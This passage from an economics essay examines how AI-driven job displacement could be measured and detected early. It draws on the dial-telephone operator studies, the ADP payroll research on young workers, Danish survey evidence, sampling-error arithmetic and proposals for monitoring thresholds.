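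Military spending then closed the gap between what the economy produced and what it could produce. Conscription also removed workers from the civilian labour force. About 8 million people were unemployed in 1940, and by 1945 the armed forces had grown by about 11 million. Full employment during the war therefore did not show whether private industry would have re-employed the people displaced by machines. Better evidence came after the soldiers returned, when unemployment in 1947 and 1948 was slightly below 4 per cent. By then few economists were still asking about the machines of the 1930s, and nobody traced the workers those machines had displaced.

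### Aggregate tests for AI

Economists now have much better national data, including a monthly survey of job vacancies that began in December 2000. Vacancies can help identify a mismatch of skills, which would raise unfilled jobs and unemployment together. They are less useful for detecting the danger that the Triple Revolution committee feared. If AI eliminated work without creating much elsewhere, unemployment would rise and vacancies would fall, just as in an ordinary recession.

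The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, instead measures how much the mix of occupations has changed. Its index adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring whether they are rises or falls, and halves the total. If copywriters fall from 2 to 1 per cent of workers, nurses rise from 2 to 3 per cent and other shares stay the same, the index is 1 per cent. This means one worker in a hundred would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

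In October 2025 the Lab compared how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how it changed as computers and the internet spread. The mix had changed slightly faster than it did as the internet spread, by about one percentage point, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The Lab found no discernible disruption from AI.

This result is good evidence against a sudden upheaval by mid-2025. One point on the index represents about 1.6 million workers in a workforce of 160 million. If AI had moved 10 million people out of writing, programming and office work and into other occupations, the index would almost certainly have shown it.

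The index is a poor measure of unemployment, though, because it rises more when displaced workers find other jobs than when they don't. Suppose 40 million of the 160 million workers are in occupations exposed to AI, and AI eliminates 2 million of their jobs. If all 2 million find work in other occupations, the exposed share falls from 25 to 23.75 per cent and the index rises by 1.25 points. If none of them finds work, the exposed share falls only to about 24.05 per cent (38 million out of 158 million) and the index rises by 0.95 points. Anyone using the index also has to look at unemployment and participation, since in the second case unemployment would rise by about 1.2 points if all 2 million kept looking for work.

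Some displacement would not raise the index. A company that replaces its junior programmers with AI and hires the same number of senior ones still employs as many programmers. AI might even lower the index. If programmers had been a growing share of the workforce and AI stopped that growth, the occupational mix would change more slowly, and a researcher could mistake the loss of job opportunities for a stable labor market.

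A steady unemployment rate is also weaker evidence against AI job displacement than it seems, because policy responds to unemployment. If AI put many people out of work, the Federal Reserve might cut interest rates, and the extra spending could create enough jobs elsewhere to keep the national rate steady. Lower immigration could also hold the rate down, much as the draft did in the 1960s.

Even a clear rise in unemployment would not settle the old argument over whether machines or weak demand caused it. Suppose AI raises the growth of output per hour from 2 to 3 per cent a year, while the labour force grows by 0.5 per cent and hours stay the same. Output must then grow by about 3.5 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. If it grows by only 2.5 per cent, unemployment rises by nearly one percentage point a year. The automation commission would have blamed weak demand, and the Triple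 Revolution committee would have blamed the machines. Both would have accepted these figures but disagreed over whether the government could have raised spending fast enough.

A small group can lose many jobs without noticeably changing any of these measures. If AI kept 300,000 recent graduates out of work, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, and it often moves that much from one month to the next. Detecting a loss of that size requires comparing those graduates with people whose work AI has not affected.

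## Comparing workers who are more and less exposed

Economists now often study a technology by comparing groups that it affects to different degrees, before and after it arrives. For example, if AI reduces the work available to young copywriters but not to young nurses, and a slump reduces it for both, the gap between the two groups is a better guide to AI's effect than either group's record alone. Kalachek used a similar approach in 1961 when he compared each group's unemployment with its own past, but he did not know which groups had been exposed to the new machines, or when. The method requires that information, along with records on many people over many years. In the 1930s and 1960s, most of those records were in census schedules that no office could have searched by hand.

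The usual estimate is difference-in-differences. Lawrence and Lowell are similar manufacturing towns ten miles apart in Massachusetts. Lawrence's telephones switched to dial in December 1924, which removed most of its operators' work, while Lowell kept manual exchanges until March 1939. The dates are real, but the employment figures below are invented.

| Share of young women with jobs | 1920 | 1930 | Change |
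|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence (dial from 1924) | 40% | 42% | +2 |
| Lowell (manual until 1939) | 41% | 45% | +4 |
| Lawrence minus Lowell | −1 | −3 | −2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of dial telephones is the change in employment in Lawrence minus the change in Lowell, or −2 points. Employment rose in Lawrence, so if we looked at that town alone, we would conclude that dial did no harm. If we compared the two towns only in 1930, we would attribute the whole three-point gap to dial, although one point of it already existed in 1920.

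This estimate is correct only if employment in Lawrence would also have risen by four points without dial, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened in Lawrence without dial, so researchers compare the two cities' trends in earlier years. If Lawrence had also gained two points less than Lowell between 1910 and 1920, the −2 might be an old trend continuing. The calculation also assumes that dial in Lawrence did not affect Lowell. Kaplan's mechanized coal mine took business from a rival without loading machines, so comparing those two mines would violate the equivalent assumption.

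### The telephone operators

The example of the two towns comes from *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a study of how dial telephones affected young women's work. In 1920 operators made up about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women, the group from which telephone companies mostly hired. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so many more women held the job over the years than at any one time. Perhaps one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 was an operator at some point.

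Preparing a telephone exchange for dial service took two or three years, but the change itself took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross used a company list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the changes. They concentrated on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once. Of these, 261 had switched by the 1940 census. Larger cities tended to switch first, so they allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. In the decades before the switch, employment, marriage and school attendance among young women had followed similar trends in the cities that switched and those that did not.

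In the cities that switched to dial, the number of young operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent. This loss was not visible in national totals, which rose from about 135,000 telephone industry operators in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930. Jerome's figures for the Bell system also showed growth. The network was expanding so quickly that manual exchanges elsewhere added more jobs than dial eliminated.

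To learn what happened to women already working as telephone operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them in the next census, by which time many had married and changed their names. They traced about 27,000 operators using a genealogy website where family historians had linked their ancestors' records. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, and then compared cities that had switched to dial service with cities that had not.

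Ten years later, operators in the cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of any age who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

A survey published by the federal Women's Bureau in 1933 shows why the comparison group matters. It was based on interviews with 78 telephone operators displaced in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries. Many women in those years stopped working when they married, so we can't tell from the survey how many of the other 27 would have left the switchboard anyway.

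Women who came of age after the switch fared much better. The share of all young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 points. The margin of error on the employment estimate is roughly 0.8 points either way, so the data can't quite rule out that none of the lost jobs was replaced. More young women became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before, and more worked in restaurants. The youngest tended to end up in lower-paid jobs.

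However, young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, and effects were also worse in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing. This fits the automation commission's later view that technology displaces particular people while demand largely decides whether they find other work.

### Books about machines

The telephone study covers one machine. Alexopoulos and Cohen (2009), in *The Media is the Measure*, tried to measure new technology in general by using Library of Congress records to count the technology books published in the United States each year from 1909 to 1949. They reasoned that books about a technology appear when it goes on sale, whereas a patent may come years earlier or never lead to a product.

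They found that employment tended to rise in the short and medium run after an unexpected increase in new titles. Automotive and electrical technology accounted for most of the effect, and other kinds of technology had little or no effect. Excluding 1934 to 1939 did not change the results much. These findings are evidence against President Roosevelt's 1940 statement to Congress that the country had not found a way to employ the surplus labour its efficient industries had created.

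The evidence is weaker than in the telephone study because Alexopoulos and Cohen compared years, not groups of workers. Their 41 years of data included two world wars and the Depression. If publishers also brought out more technical books when they expected good business, books and jobs would rise together even if neither caused the other. But national totals include the jobs that cars created for mechanics and filling-station attendants, which a comparison between two towns that both had cars would miss. Total employment can still rise despite heavy losses in one trade, as the operators' case shows.

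### Young workers in American payroll records

ChatGPT became available across the country on the same day in November 2022, so there is no AI equivalent of Lowell. Most researchers instead compare occupations, using exposure scores to decide which ones AI affects most. This design is weaker because programmers and roofers differ in many more ways than two neighbouring towns do.

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The November 2025 version reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed. The latest version (2026) follows a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and puts the relative fall at 19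 per cent.

The new figure of 19 per cent can be worked out by hand. The economists ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. So for every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were about 89 in the more exposed group and 110 in the other at the end. Since 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 per cent below what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs.

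It is tempting to read the successive headline figures as a steady rise from 13 to 16 to 19 per cent, but the method changed along the way:

| Data up to | Adjusted for changes at each firm | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | – |
| June 2026 | – | 19% |

The adjusted estimates compare exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month. If a bank freezes all hiring because its profits have fallen, the freeze affects both groups and drops out of the comparison. The unadjusted figure does not remove such shocks. Over the only period that the unadjusted measure covers twice, the gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent, which is less than the headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the unadjusted figure because it involves fewer choices. They also found that the adjusted estimates had become more sensitive to how they prepared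 the data.

The gap is confined to young workers. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths rose by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment rose by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a national index like the Yale Budget Lab's could easily miss the change.

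Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, but did not fall in the same way where people mostly work on tasks together with Claude. This difference is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because a general shock to office work would not obviously produce it.

### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

A group's employment can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join. In the payroll data, both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 at all ages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the departure rate fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed, whereas a wave of AI layoffs would have raised it. The employment gap between the two groups came from hiring. Workers age out of the 22–25 group within four years, so employers can shrink it quickly by hiring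 less, without dismissing anyone.

Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite one contrary study, Hyman and colleagues (2026), which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California.

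Hiring can also slow for reasons other than AI. When few workers quit, employers have few vacancies to fill, which hurts people looking for a first job most. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. A general hiring slowdown could therefore hit exposed workers in their early twenties especially hard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

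### Other explanations for the gap

Other changes also affected young office workers around the time ChatGPT appeared. The payroll researchers' first paper drew objections at once, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. The Federal Reserve had begun raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and companies may stop recruiting when borrowing is expensive. However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction jobs, which AI hardly affects. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths moved only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on software firms and banks. A better argument against the interest-rate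 explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, although higher rates may have helped to open it.

A change in American tax law is easier to dismiss as the cause of the gap. From 2022 companies could no longer deduct research spending, including software development, in the year they spent it, which made programmers more expensive to employ. If this were the cause, excluding programmers and technology companies would largely remove the gap. But the gap barely changes without computer occupations and is only slightly smaller without technology firms. The same results are evidence against the idea that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring.

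Pandemic over-hiring across office work is a harder problem. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It had fallen back to its starting level by November 2022, and by mid-2026 it was about 17 points below that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have ended in late 2022, which is a strong argument against attributing the whole decline to the after-effects of the pandemic.

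It is a weaker reply to the objection that the decline began before AI could have caused it. The 13-point fall took a little over two years and the 17-point fall about three and a half, so exposed occupations were falling behind by about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT. An economist who treats 2018–19 as normal can attribute all 17 points to something that happened after November 2022, while one who extends the trend from mid-2020 would have expected the whole fall anyway. Frank and colleagues (2026) also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Since the groups were not moving in parallel beforehand, the estimate depends on which earlier period best shows what would otherwise have happened, and this remains unsettled.

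Education is the other open problem. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved from 18 points to 9 and was only marginally distinguishable from zero. One interpretation is that something else, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates, and the first estimate wrongly counted that harm as an effect of AI. The other is that AI is good at the things people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so there are no graduate jobs there to compare with the exposed ones.

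Researchers also disagree about remote work, which may make companies less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it made little difference in the payroll data, even when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. The disagreement may come from the data or from how each team defined a junior worker. In their summary of the 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates", which seems right given the education and pre-ChatGPT results.

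### Employers with and without AI

A more direct test compares employers that have adopted AI with those that have not. The payroll researchers can't do this because ADP removes firms' names. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. Each worked in one of 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development, journalism and customer support. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and jobs.

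A comparison of people who used chatbots with people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared, found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff no differently from other workplaces, including staff at the start of their careers.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as the American study had found in the United States. But the employers that had adopted chatbots did not drive the fall. If AI were replacing beginners directly, those employers should have cut back most. This is the most serious evidence against blaming AI for the American gap.

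The Danish study is not decisive, for three reasons. First, the comparison group was using AI too. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work. Second, an employer without AI may stop recruiting because it expects to need fewer people soon, or because it is losing business to a rival that has AI, as Kaplan's unmechanized mine did. Either would reduce young people's jobs at the employers that the study treats as unaffected. Third, the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. That can't fully explain why the Danish and American results differ, though, because the American gap was already large by then.

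Two other studies from 2026 differ in a similar way. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker (2026) found in American government records that fewer people were entering entry-level jobs, which agrees with the payroll data. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that many firms had adopted generative AI but perceived little effect on employment. Rodgers and Kassens (2026) link young Americans' difficulties to a general slowdown in hiring, which could produce both results.

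### Why a gap is not a count of lost jobs

Even if AI had caused the whole 19 per cent gap, we could not calculate from it how many jobs were lost. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the payroll sample were in the two most exposed fifths and 43 were in the rest. The exposed group then shrank by 11 per cent to about 51, while the other grew by 10 per cent to about 47, for a total of 98. If the exposed group had also grown by 10 per cent, it would have had 63 workers, 12 more than it did. The comparison therefore suggests that 12 jobs are missing for every 100 young workers, although the total fell by only two.

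The figure of 12 assumes that employment in the less exposed jobs would have grown by 10 per cent without AI. But some people who could not find work as programmers may have become nursing aides or electricians, which would have raised employment in the less exposed jobs. Suppose that without AI both groups would have shrunk by 2 per cent, to about 56 and 42, and that AI then moved five people from the first group to the second. The result would be the same 51 and 47, and the same 19 per cent gap, but AI would not have reduced total employment.

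The comparison can also understate job losses. If AI had also led shops and restaurants to hire fewer young people, perhaps because laid-off office workers were spending less, both groups would have lost jobs, and the gap between them would not have included the losses they shared. Similarly, if dial telephones had changed the demand for typists equally in every American city, the telephone study could not have detected the change by comparing cities.

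The 19 per cent is also hard to apply to the whole country, because the firms in the payroll sample are not typical. They are larger than average, have more exposed jobs, and were in the sample throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

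The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs fell behind by 7 points in the payroll data but pulled ahead by 25 in the survey. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's 2024 revision of the survey's population weights. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside the payroll sample.

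Even with the total for the age group, we cannot tell how many jobs young workers lost to AI, because that depends on how fast the total would have grown without it. If the total would have shrunk by 2 per cent anyway, young workers in the sample lost no jobs to AI overall. If it would have grown by 6 per cent, as employment in the whole sample did, they lost 8 jobs per 100. If it would have grown by 10 per cent, they lost 12 per 100. All three possibilities are consistent with the 19 per cent gap.

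## How early a change can be detected

The first payroll study of young workers and AI appeared in August 2025 with figures that ran to July. It was unusually prompt, yet it came 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and economists still disagree about what it means. Detection lag is made up of four separate waits:

- from the adoption of a technology to the loss of jobs
- from the loss of jobs to the survey or record that captures it
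- from the survey to publication
- from publication to an agreed reading of the figures

Managers, government statisticians and economists learned how the dial telephone affected operators at very different times. Managers knew two or three years in advance that an exchange's operators would lose their jobs. Lawrence switched to dial in December 1924, but census-takers did not count operators again until April 1930. In February 1932, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) reported that dial service cut the openings for operators by about two-thirds, and that about a third of American telephones had dials by the end of 1930. Economists did not establish what had become of the operators until 2024.

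| Case | When jobs were lost | When investigators collected data | Publication | Job loss to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell telephone operators | 1921–30 | Company figures to 1930 | February 1932 | 1 to 11 years |
| Jerome's plants | From 1920 | Mostly 1925 | 1934 | 9 to 14 years |
| Amoskeag mills | September 1935 | Late 1936 | 1939 | More than 3 years |
| Greenberg's factory industries | 1957–61 | Annual figures to 1961 | July 1964 | 3 to 7 years |
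| Five plants of the early 1960s | 1960–62 | 6 to 21 months after the layoffs | 1964 | 2 to 4 years |
| Young workers in AI-exposed jobs | From late 2022 | Monthly to July 2025 | August 2025 | Up to 33 months |

The first alarm of the 1920s also came late. A speaker quoted in *Unemployment in the United States* traced it to the 1923 Census of Manufactures, which counted fewer factory workers than the 1919 census had. The 1925 census showed another fall. So in the late 1920s economists were arguing about losses that had begun with the slump of 1920–21.

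### Clague's forecast

Clague probably made the first proposal for an early warning, in a 1931 memorandum. He suggested that annual indexes of output per man-hour might yield trend lines that would "forecast the rise of unemployment problems" while those problems were still at an early stage. The idea fits his example of the firm that buys machines in a boom and lays off workers in the slump. Output per man-hour rises as soon as the machines run, so an economist tracking it could see the danger perhaps years before the layoffs.

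Clague also noted that the forecast would have raised a false alarm in the car and tyre industries, where productivity had risen sharply without any loss of jobs. The economist Sumner Slichter raised the opposite problem. He thought changes in what people bought probably caused far more unemployment than machines did. If so, the worst job losses would occur in industries with ordinary-looking productivity figures, and the forecast would miss them.

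The forecast required figures collected in the same way every year. In the 1890s the government made a huge comparison of hand and machine labour, but Clague called it "wholly useless except as a historical document" because nobody could link a later survey to it.

### The committee's $200,000

Hoover's committee adopted much of this. In February 1931 it recommended continuous figures for output per man-hour in as many industries as possible. Where those figures or the unemployment figures were worrying, investigators were to study the industry closely and trace a sample of the workers it had displaced. The committee wanted this work to be a continuing duty of the federal government. According to the report printed by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the committee asked for an extra $200,000 for the bureau in the next fiscal year, $50,000 of it at once.

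The sum was half of the bureau's budget of $399,000 for the year to June 1931. According to *The First Hundred Years*, a history of the bureau, its funds rose to $580,000 the following year, including a supplement of $140,000, and then fell to $450,000. It is unclear how much of the increase was a response to the committee's request. The history adds that extra money in these years often arrived too late in the fiscal year for the bureau to use, and that budget officials then cut the same amount from its next request.

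The money did pay for some research. The *Twentieth Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1932) lists studies of cigar machines, road building, sheet steel, cinema musicians, automatic signals at level crossings and the dial telephone. In January 1932 the bureau also began asking employers for man-hours, the figure most needed for Clague's forecast, but too few firms kept these records for it to publish the results. The Secretary of Labor appointed another committee on technological unemployment, which borrowed five of the bureau's staff for a total of twelve months' work at the bureau's expense. The bureau gained 40 employees that year, all temporary.

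Its head, Ethelbert Stewart, lost his job on 1 July 1932. He was 74, and a new economy law forced federal employees of retirement age to leave unless the president exempted them. The Secretary of Labor, William Doak, would not ask for an exemption. *Time* attributed his refusal to an incident that spring. Doak had told reporters that employment was rising, and they went to Stewart to check. Stewart telephoned Doak to say the figures did not support the claim. Doak then called the reporters back, told them to disregard it, and berated Stewart in front of them.

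The relief agency took over most of the work in the later 1930s, and its joint surveys with the bureau were complete by 1939. According to *Isador Lubin*, the history's chapter on Stewart's successor, the bureau did not get a permanent division for productivity and technology until the start of 1941, ten years after the committee's request. The country was at war by the end of that year, and the division was soon also surveying absenteeism in munitions plants.

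Congress tried again during the automation debate, with a 1962 training law that required the Secretary of Labor to develop ways of detecting the effects of automation in advance. Kremen's *MDTA*, an account of the law, quotes President Kennedy telling Congress in 1961 that mass unemployment in a time of prosperity "would be intolerable". When a new training law replaced the old one, Congress repealed the requirement on 28 December 1973, the month after a recession began (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019).

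Programmes of this kind start late because Congress pays for them only when unemployment is already high, and by then nobody can collect figures for the earlier years. Hoover's committee found that the bureau's series for shops, hotels and mines went back only to 1928 or later, and judged that the gap could not be filled. The programmes stop early because monitoring looks like a waste of money in quiet years, even though those years show what is normal. If Congress's budget cuts had not ended the mass layoff programme in 2013, it would have supplied ten years of such figures before generative AI arrived.

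### How fast the figures arrive now

In 1932 the bureau could not begin its final tabulation of a month's payroll reports before the 9th of the next month, and it issued a summary on about the 16th. The main monthly employment figures now usually appear on the first Friday of the next month, so ninety years of better machinery have gained a week or two. The larger delays are in sources that give more detail. These are the usual schedules:

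| Source | Frequency | Delay | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | 5 days | State |
| Current Population Survey (households) | Monthly | About 3 weeks after the survey week | Age, schooling and occupation, from a small sample |
| Job openings survey | Monthly | About 5 weeks after the month ends | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs by industry, but not by occupation |
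| Payroll tax records | Quarterly | About 5 months after the quarter ends | Nearly every payroll job, by industry and county, but not by age or occupation |
| Occupational wage survey | Yearly | About 11 months after the May it refers to | About 830 occupations, but not by age |
| ADP payroll records, as used in the 2026 study | Monthly | About 2 months | Age and occupation, at ADP's client firms only |

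No official source is quick, large and detailed at once. To find out whether firms are hiring fewer young copywriters, for example, an economist needs data on both workers' age and their occupation. Only the household survey provides both within weeks, and its sample includes very few young copywriters.

The occupational wage survey detects changes more slowly than its yearly schedule suggests. Each edition combines three years of employers' reports, because one year's reports would be too few to measure small occupations. If employers cut half of all copywriting jobs in a single month, the next edition would show only part of the loss, and the full loss would take about three years to appear.

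### What a sample can show

Suppose that 1,000 of the people in the household survey belong to some group, such as young office workers, and that 5 per cent of them are unemployed. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points.

The change between two months contains the chance error of both, so its standard error is 0.7 × √2, or about 1 point. By convention, analysts treat a change as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, so they would treat a rise from 5 to 6.5 per cent as noise. Each person in the survey stands for about 3,300 others, so the group has about 3.3 million members, and a rise of that size would mean that 50,000 more of them were out of work.

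The formula assumes that statisticians pick each person separately, but interviewers question everyone of working age in clusters of neighbouring homes. Neighbours and relatives tend to fare similarly in the local labour market. The statisticians also give some answers more weight than others. If these features raise the variance by half, the standard error for one month grows from 0.69 to 0.84 points.

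The overlap in the survey's sample from month to month, by contrast, makes changes easier to detect. A household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four, so about three-quarters of the households in one month are there again in the next. If the sample includes too many unemployed people in March, it will probably include too many in April, and much of the error cancels in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.4 between the two months' errors, the standard error of the change is 0.84 × √(2 × 0.6), or 0.92 points, so a change would have to exceed about 1.8 points. The 0.4 and the extra half are both illustrative and vary from group to group, but the simple rule of 2 points seems close enough for most purposes.

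The smallest measured rise an analyst can safely report under the rule is 1.8 points. If unemployment in the group truly rises by that much, the measured rise will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. An analyst has a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise of about 2.6 points, or roughly 86,000 people.

### What it costs to be quicker

Analysts can reduce the noise by averaging several months. Because the survey interviews the same households in more than one month, twelve months of data hold much less information than twelve separate samples. If they hold about as much as five, the standard error of a yearly average is 0.84/√5, or 0.38 points, and a difference between two years can be distinguished from noise once it exceeds about 1 point.

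Averaging also makes sudden changes slower to detect. Suppose the group's unemployment jumps by 2 points in January and stays there. A monthly comparison has a little better than an even chance of catching the jump in February, when the January figures appear. The twelve-month average rises by only a sixth of a point each month, so it doesn't rise by a full point until the June figures. Averaging is better for slow changes that a monthly comparison would probably never catch, and slow changes may be more likely if employers mostly respond to AI by hiring less.

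Faster collection has its own risks. Hoover had asked Stewart for an experimental weekly index of employment, and in January 1930 he announced on the basis of its first returns that "the tide of employment has changed in the right direction." Frances Perkins objected that a few days' figures were too little to go on, and the bureau's regular monthly figures for January then supported her. Because the weekly series was new, nobody could have known how much it normally moved from week to week.

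Estimates from quick samples of employers also become less accurate over time. In the 1920s statisticians at the Federal Reserve Board found that the bureau's factory index had been falling nearly 2 per cent a year too fast, because the bureau was slow to add new firms and industries to its list. In a factory workforce of about 8.5 million, this error alone would have looked like the loss of up to 170,000 jobs a year, which readers could easily have blamed on machines. Hoover's committee urged the bureau to correct its figures regularly against the Census of Manufactures, and the bureau began doing so in 1934. The modern monthly payroll survey has the same weakness, though its errors can also make employment look too high. In September 2025 the bureau estimated from tax records that the survey had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000 jobs.

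Private payroll data are timely and detailed, and because they cover millions of workers, the sampling error is small. But a large sample of unusual firms can still misrepresent the country, and the ADP records and the American Community Survey give very different results for the most exposed young workers. A company can also change its records, clients or terms of access at any time. Hoover's committee welcomed outside help in 1931 on condition that helpers used the government's own forms to collect data and kept firms' answers confidential. A contract with similar terms would make payroll companies' figures more useful for monitoring, though it would cost money every year.

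### Linking adoption to payrolls

Records that link a firm's adoption of AI to its payroll would do most to shorten the last delay, between publishing the figures and agreeing on what they mean. Clague proposed a similar system in which one agency would collect hours of work, another would supply output, and the two would match their figures for the same list of firms. Pig-iron makers had told the bureau's field staff that they already sent their output figures to Washington every year, and one claimed that at least five government offices had asked for them.

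The Census Bureau's business survey has asked firms about their use of AI every two weeks since 2023, and payroll tax records show their monthly employment. By matching the two, researchers could find when each firm adopted AI and compare its later employment with that of similar firms that had not.

Such a comparison could detect much smaller effects than the household survey can. Suppose that 5,000 firms with 100 employees each adopt AI in the same year, that 5,000 similar firms do not, and that employment at a typical firm of this size changes by about 20 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to AI. The average change for each group has a standard error of 20/√5,000, or 0.28 per cent, and the gap between the groups has a standard error of 0.4 per cent. A gap of 0.8 per cent, or 4,000 jobs, would be twice its standard error and so detectable, whereas in the household survey about one respondent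 represents 4,000 people.

Linked records would arrive five months or more after the event, later than the ADP data. They would also need strict rules about who could see them and the consent of the states, which own the underlying wage reports. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could still mislead, because the first group may have been growing faster anyway and the second may shrink as it loses business to the first. The firms that answer questions about AI may also not be typical. Hoover's committee had the same concern about firms that kept records of man-hours, and suggested publishing their employment separately for a few months to see whether it moved with everyone else's. The same check would work for firms that answer questions about AI.

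### Thresholds and false alarms

Researchers disagree about published figures partly because they decide what counts as a large effect after seeing them. Setting a threshold beforehand prevents this. The rule would have to specify the group, the comparison group, the data source, the size of the change and how many months it must last.

The best-known rule of this kind is for recessions. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government automatically send money to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The rule would have identified every American recession since 1970 early on. Unemployment reached the threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed, partly because the rate had risen through growth in the labour force as well as job losses. It was immediately clear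 that the threshold had been reached, but people disagreed about what that meant.

A monitor of AI would face that problem in many groups at once. The household survey has enough people in the labour force for about 50 groups of 1,000. Suppose that unemployment has truly risen by 2.6 points in five of the groups and has not changed in the other 45. With the standard error of 0.92 points worked out above, two possible thresholds would perform as follows:

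| Threshold | Real rises caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points | 4 of 5 | About one a month |
| 2.6 points | 2 or 3 of 5 | About one every nine months |

Whether a low or a high alarm threshold is better depends on what the alarm triggers. If it triggers payments to a whole occupation, a false alarm every month would be expensive and would soon discredit the system. If it only sends investigators to talk to 30 employers, a false alarm takes up a few weeks of their time, while a missed change could leave tens of thousands of people without help. This favours a low threshold for starting an inquiry and a higher one, with confirmation from a second source, for spending large sums. In 1931 Hoover's committee proposed the first part of this design, a close study of an industry when its figures were doubtful. Clague added that investigators should also look at industries where the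 index showed no change, which would help to catch what the thresholds missed.

A published rule also protects the people who apply it. Stewart had to decide on the telephone whether to contradict his minister. An official who only reports whether a figure has passed a threshold that everyone agreed on years before is harder to blame. The president can still dismiss that official, as the events of August 2025 showed.

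### Steps taken by 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor, which would publish regular analyses of AI's effect on jobs and plan for several possible levels of disruption. It also called for the statistical agencies to use data they already collected, such as the Census Bureau's business survey. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its exposure categories. A threshold needs a list of exposed occupations that is the same for every analyst and fixed before the results come in, and these categories provide one. The list will become outdated, and each revision will break the series unless the bureau also keeps publishing figures on the old list.

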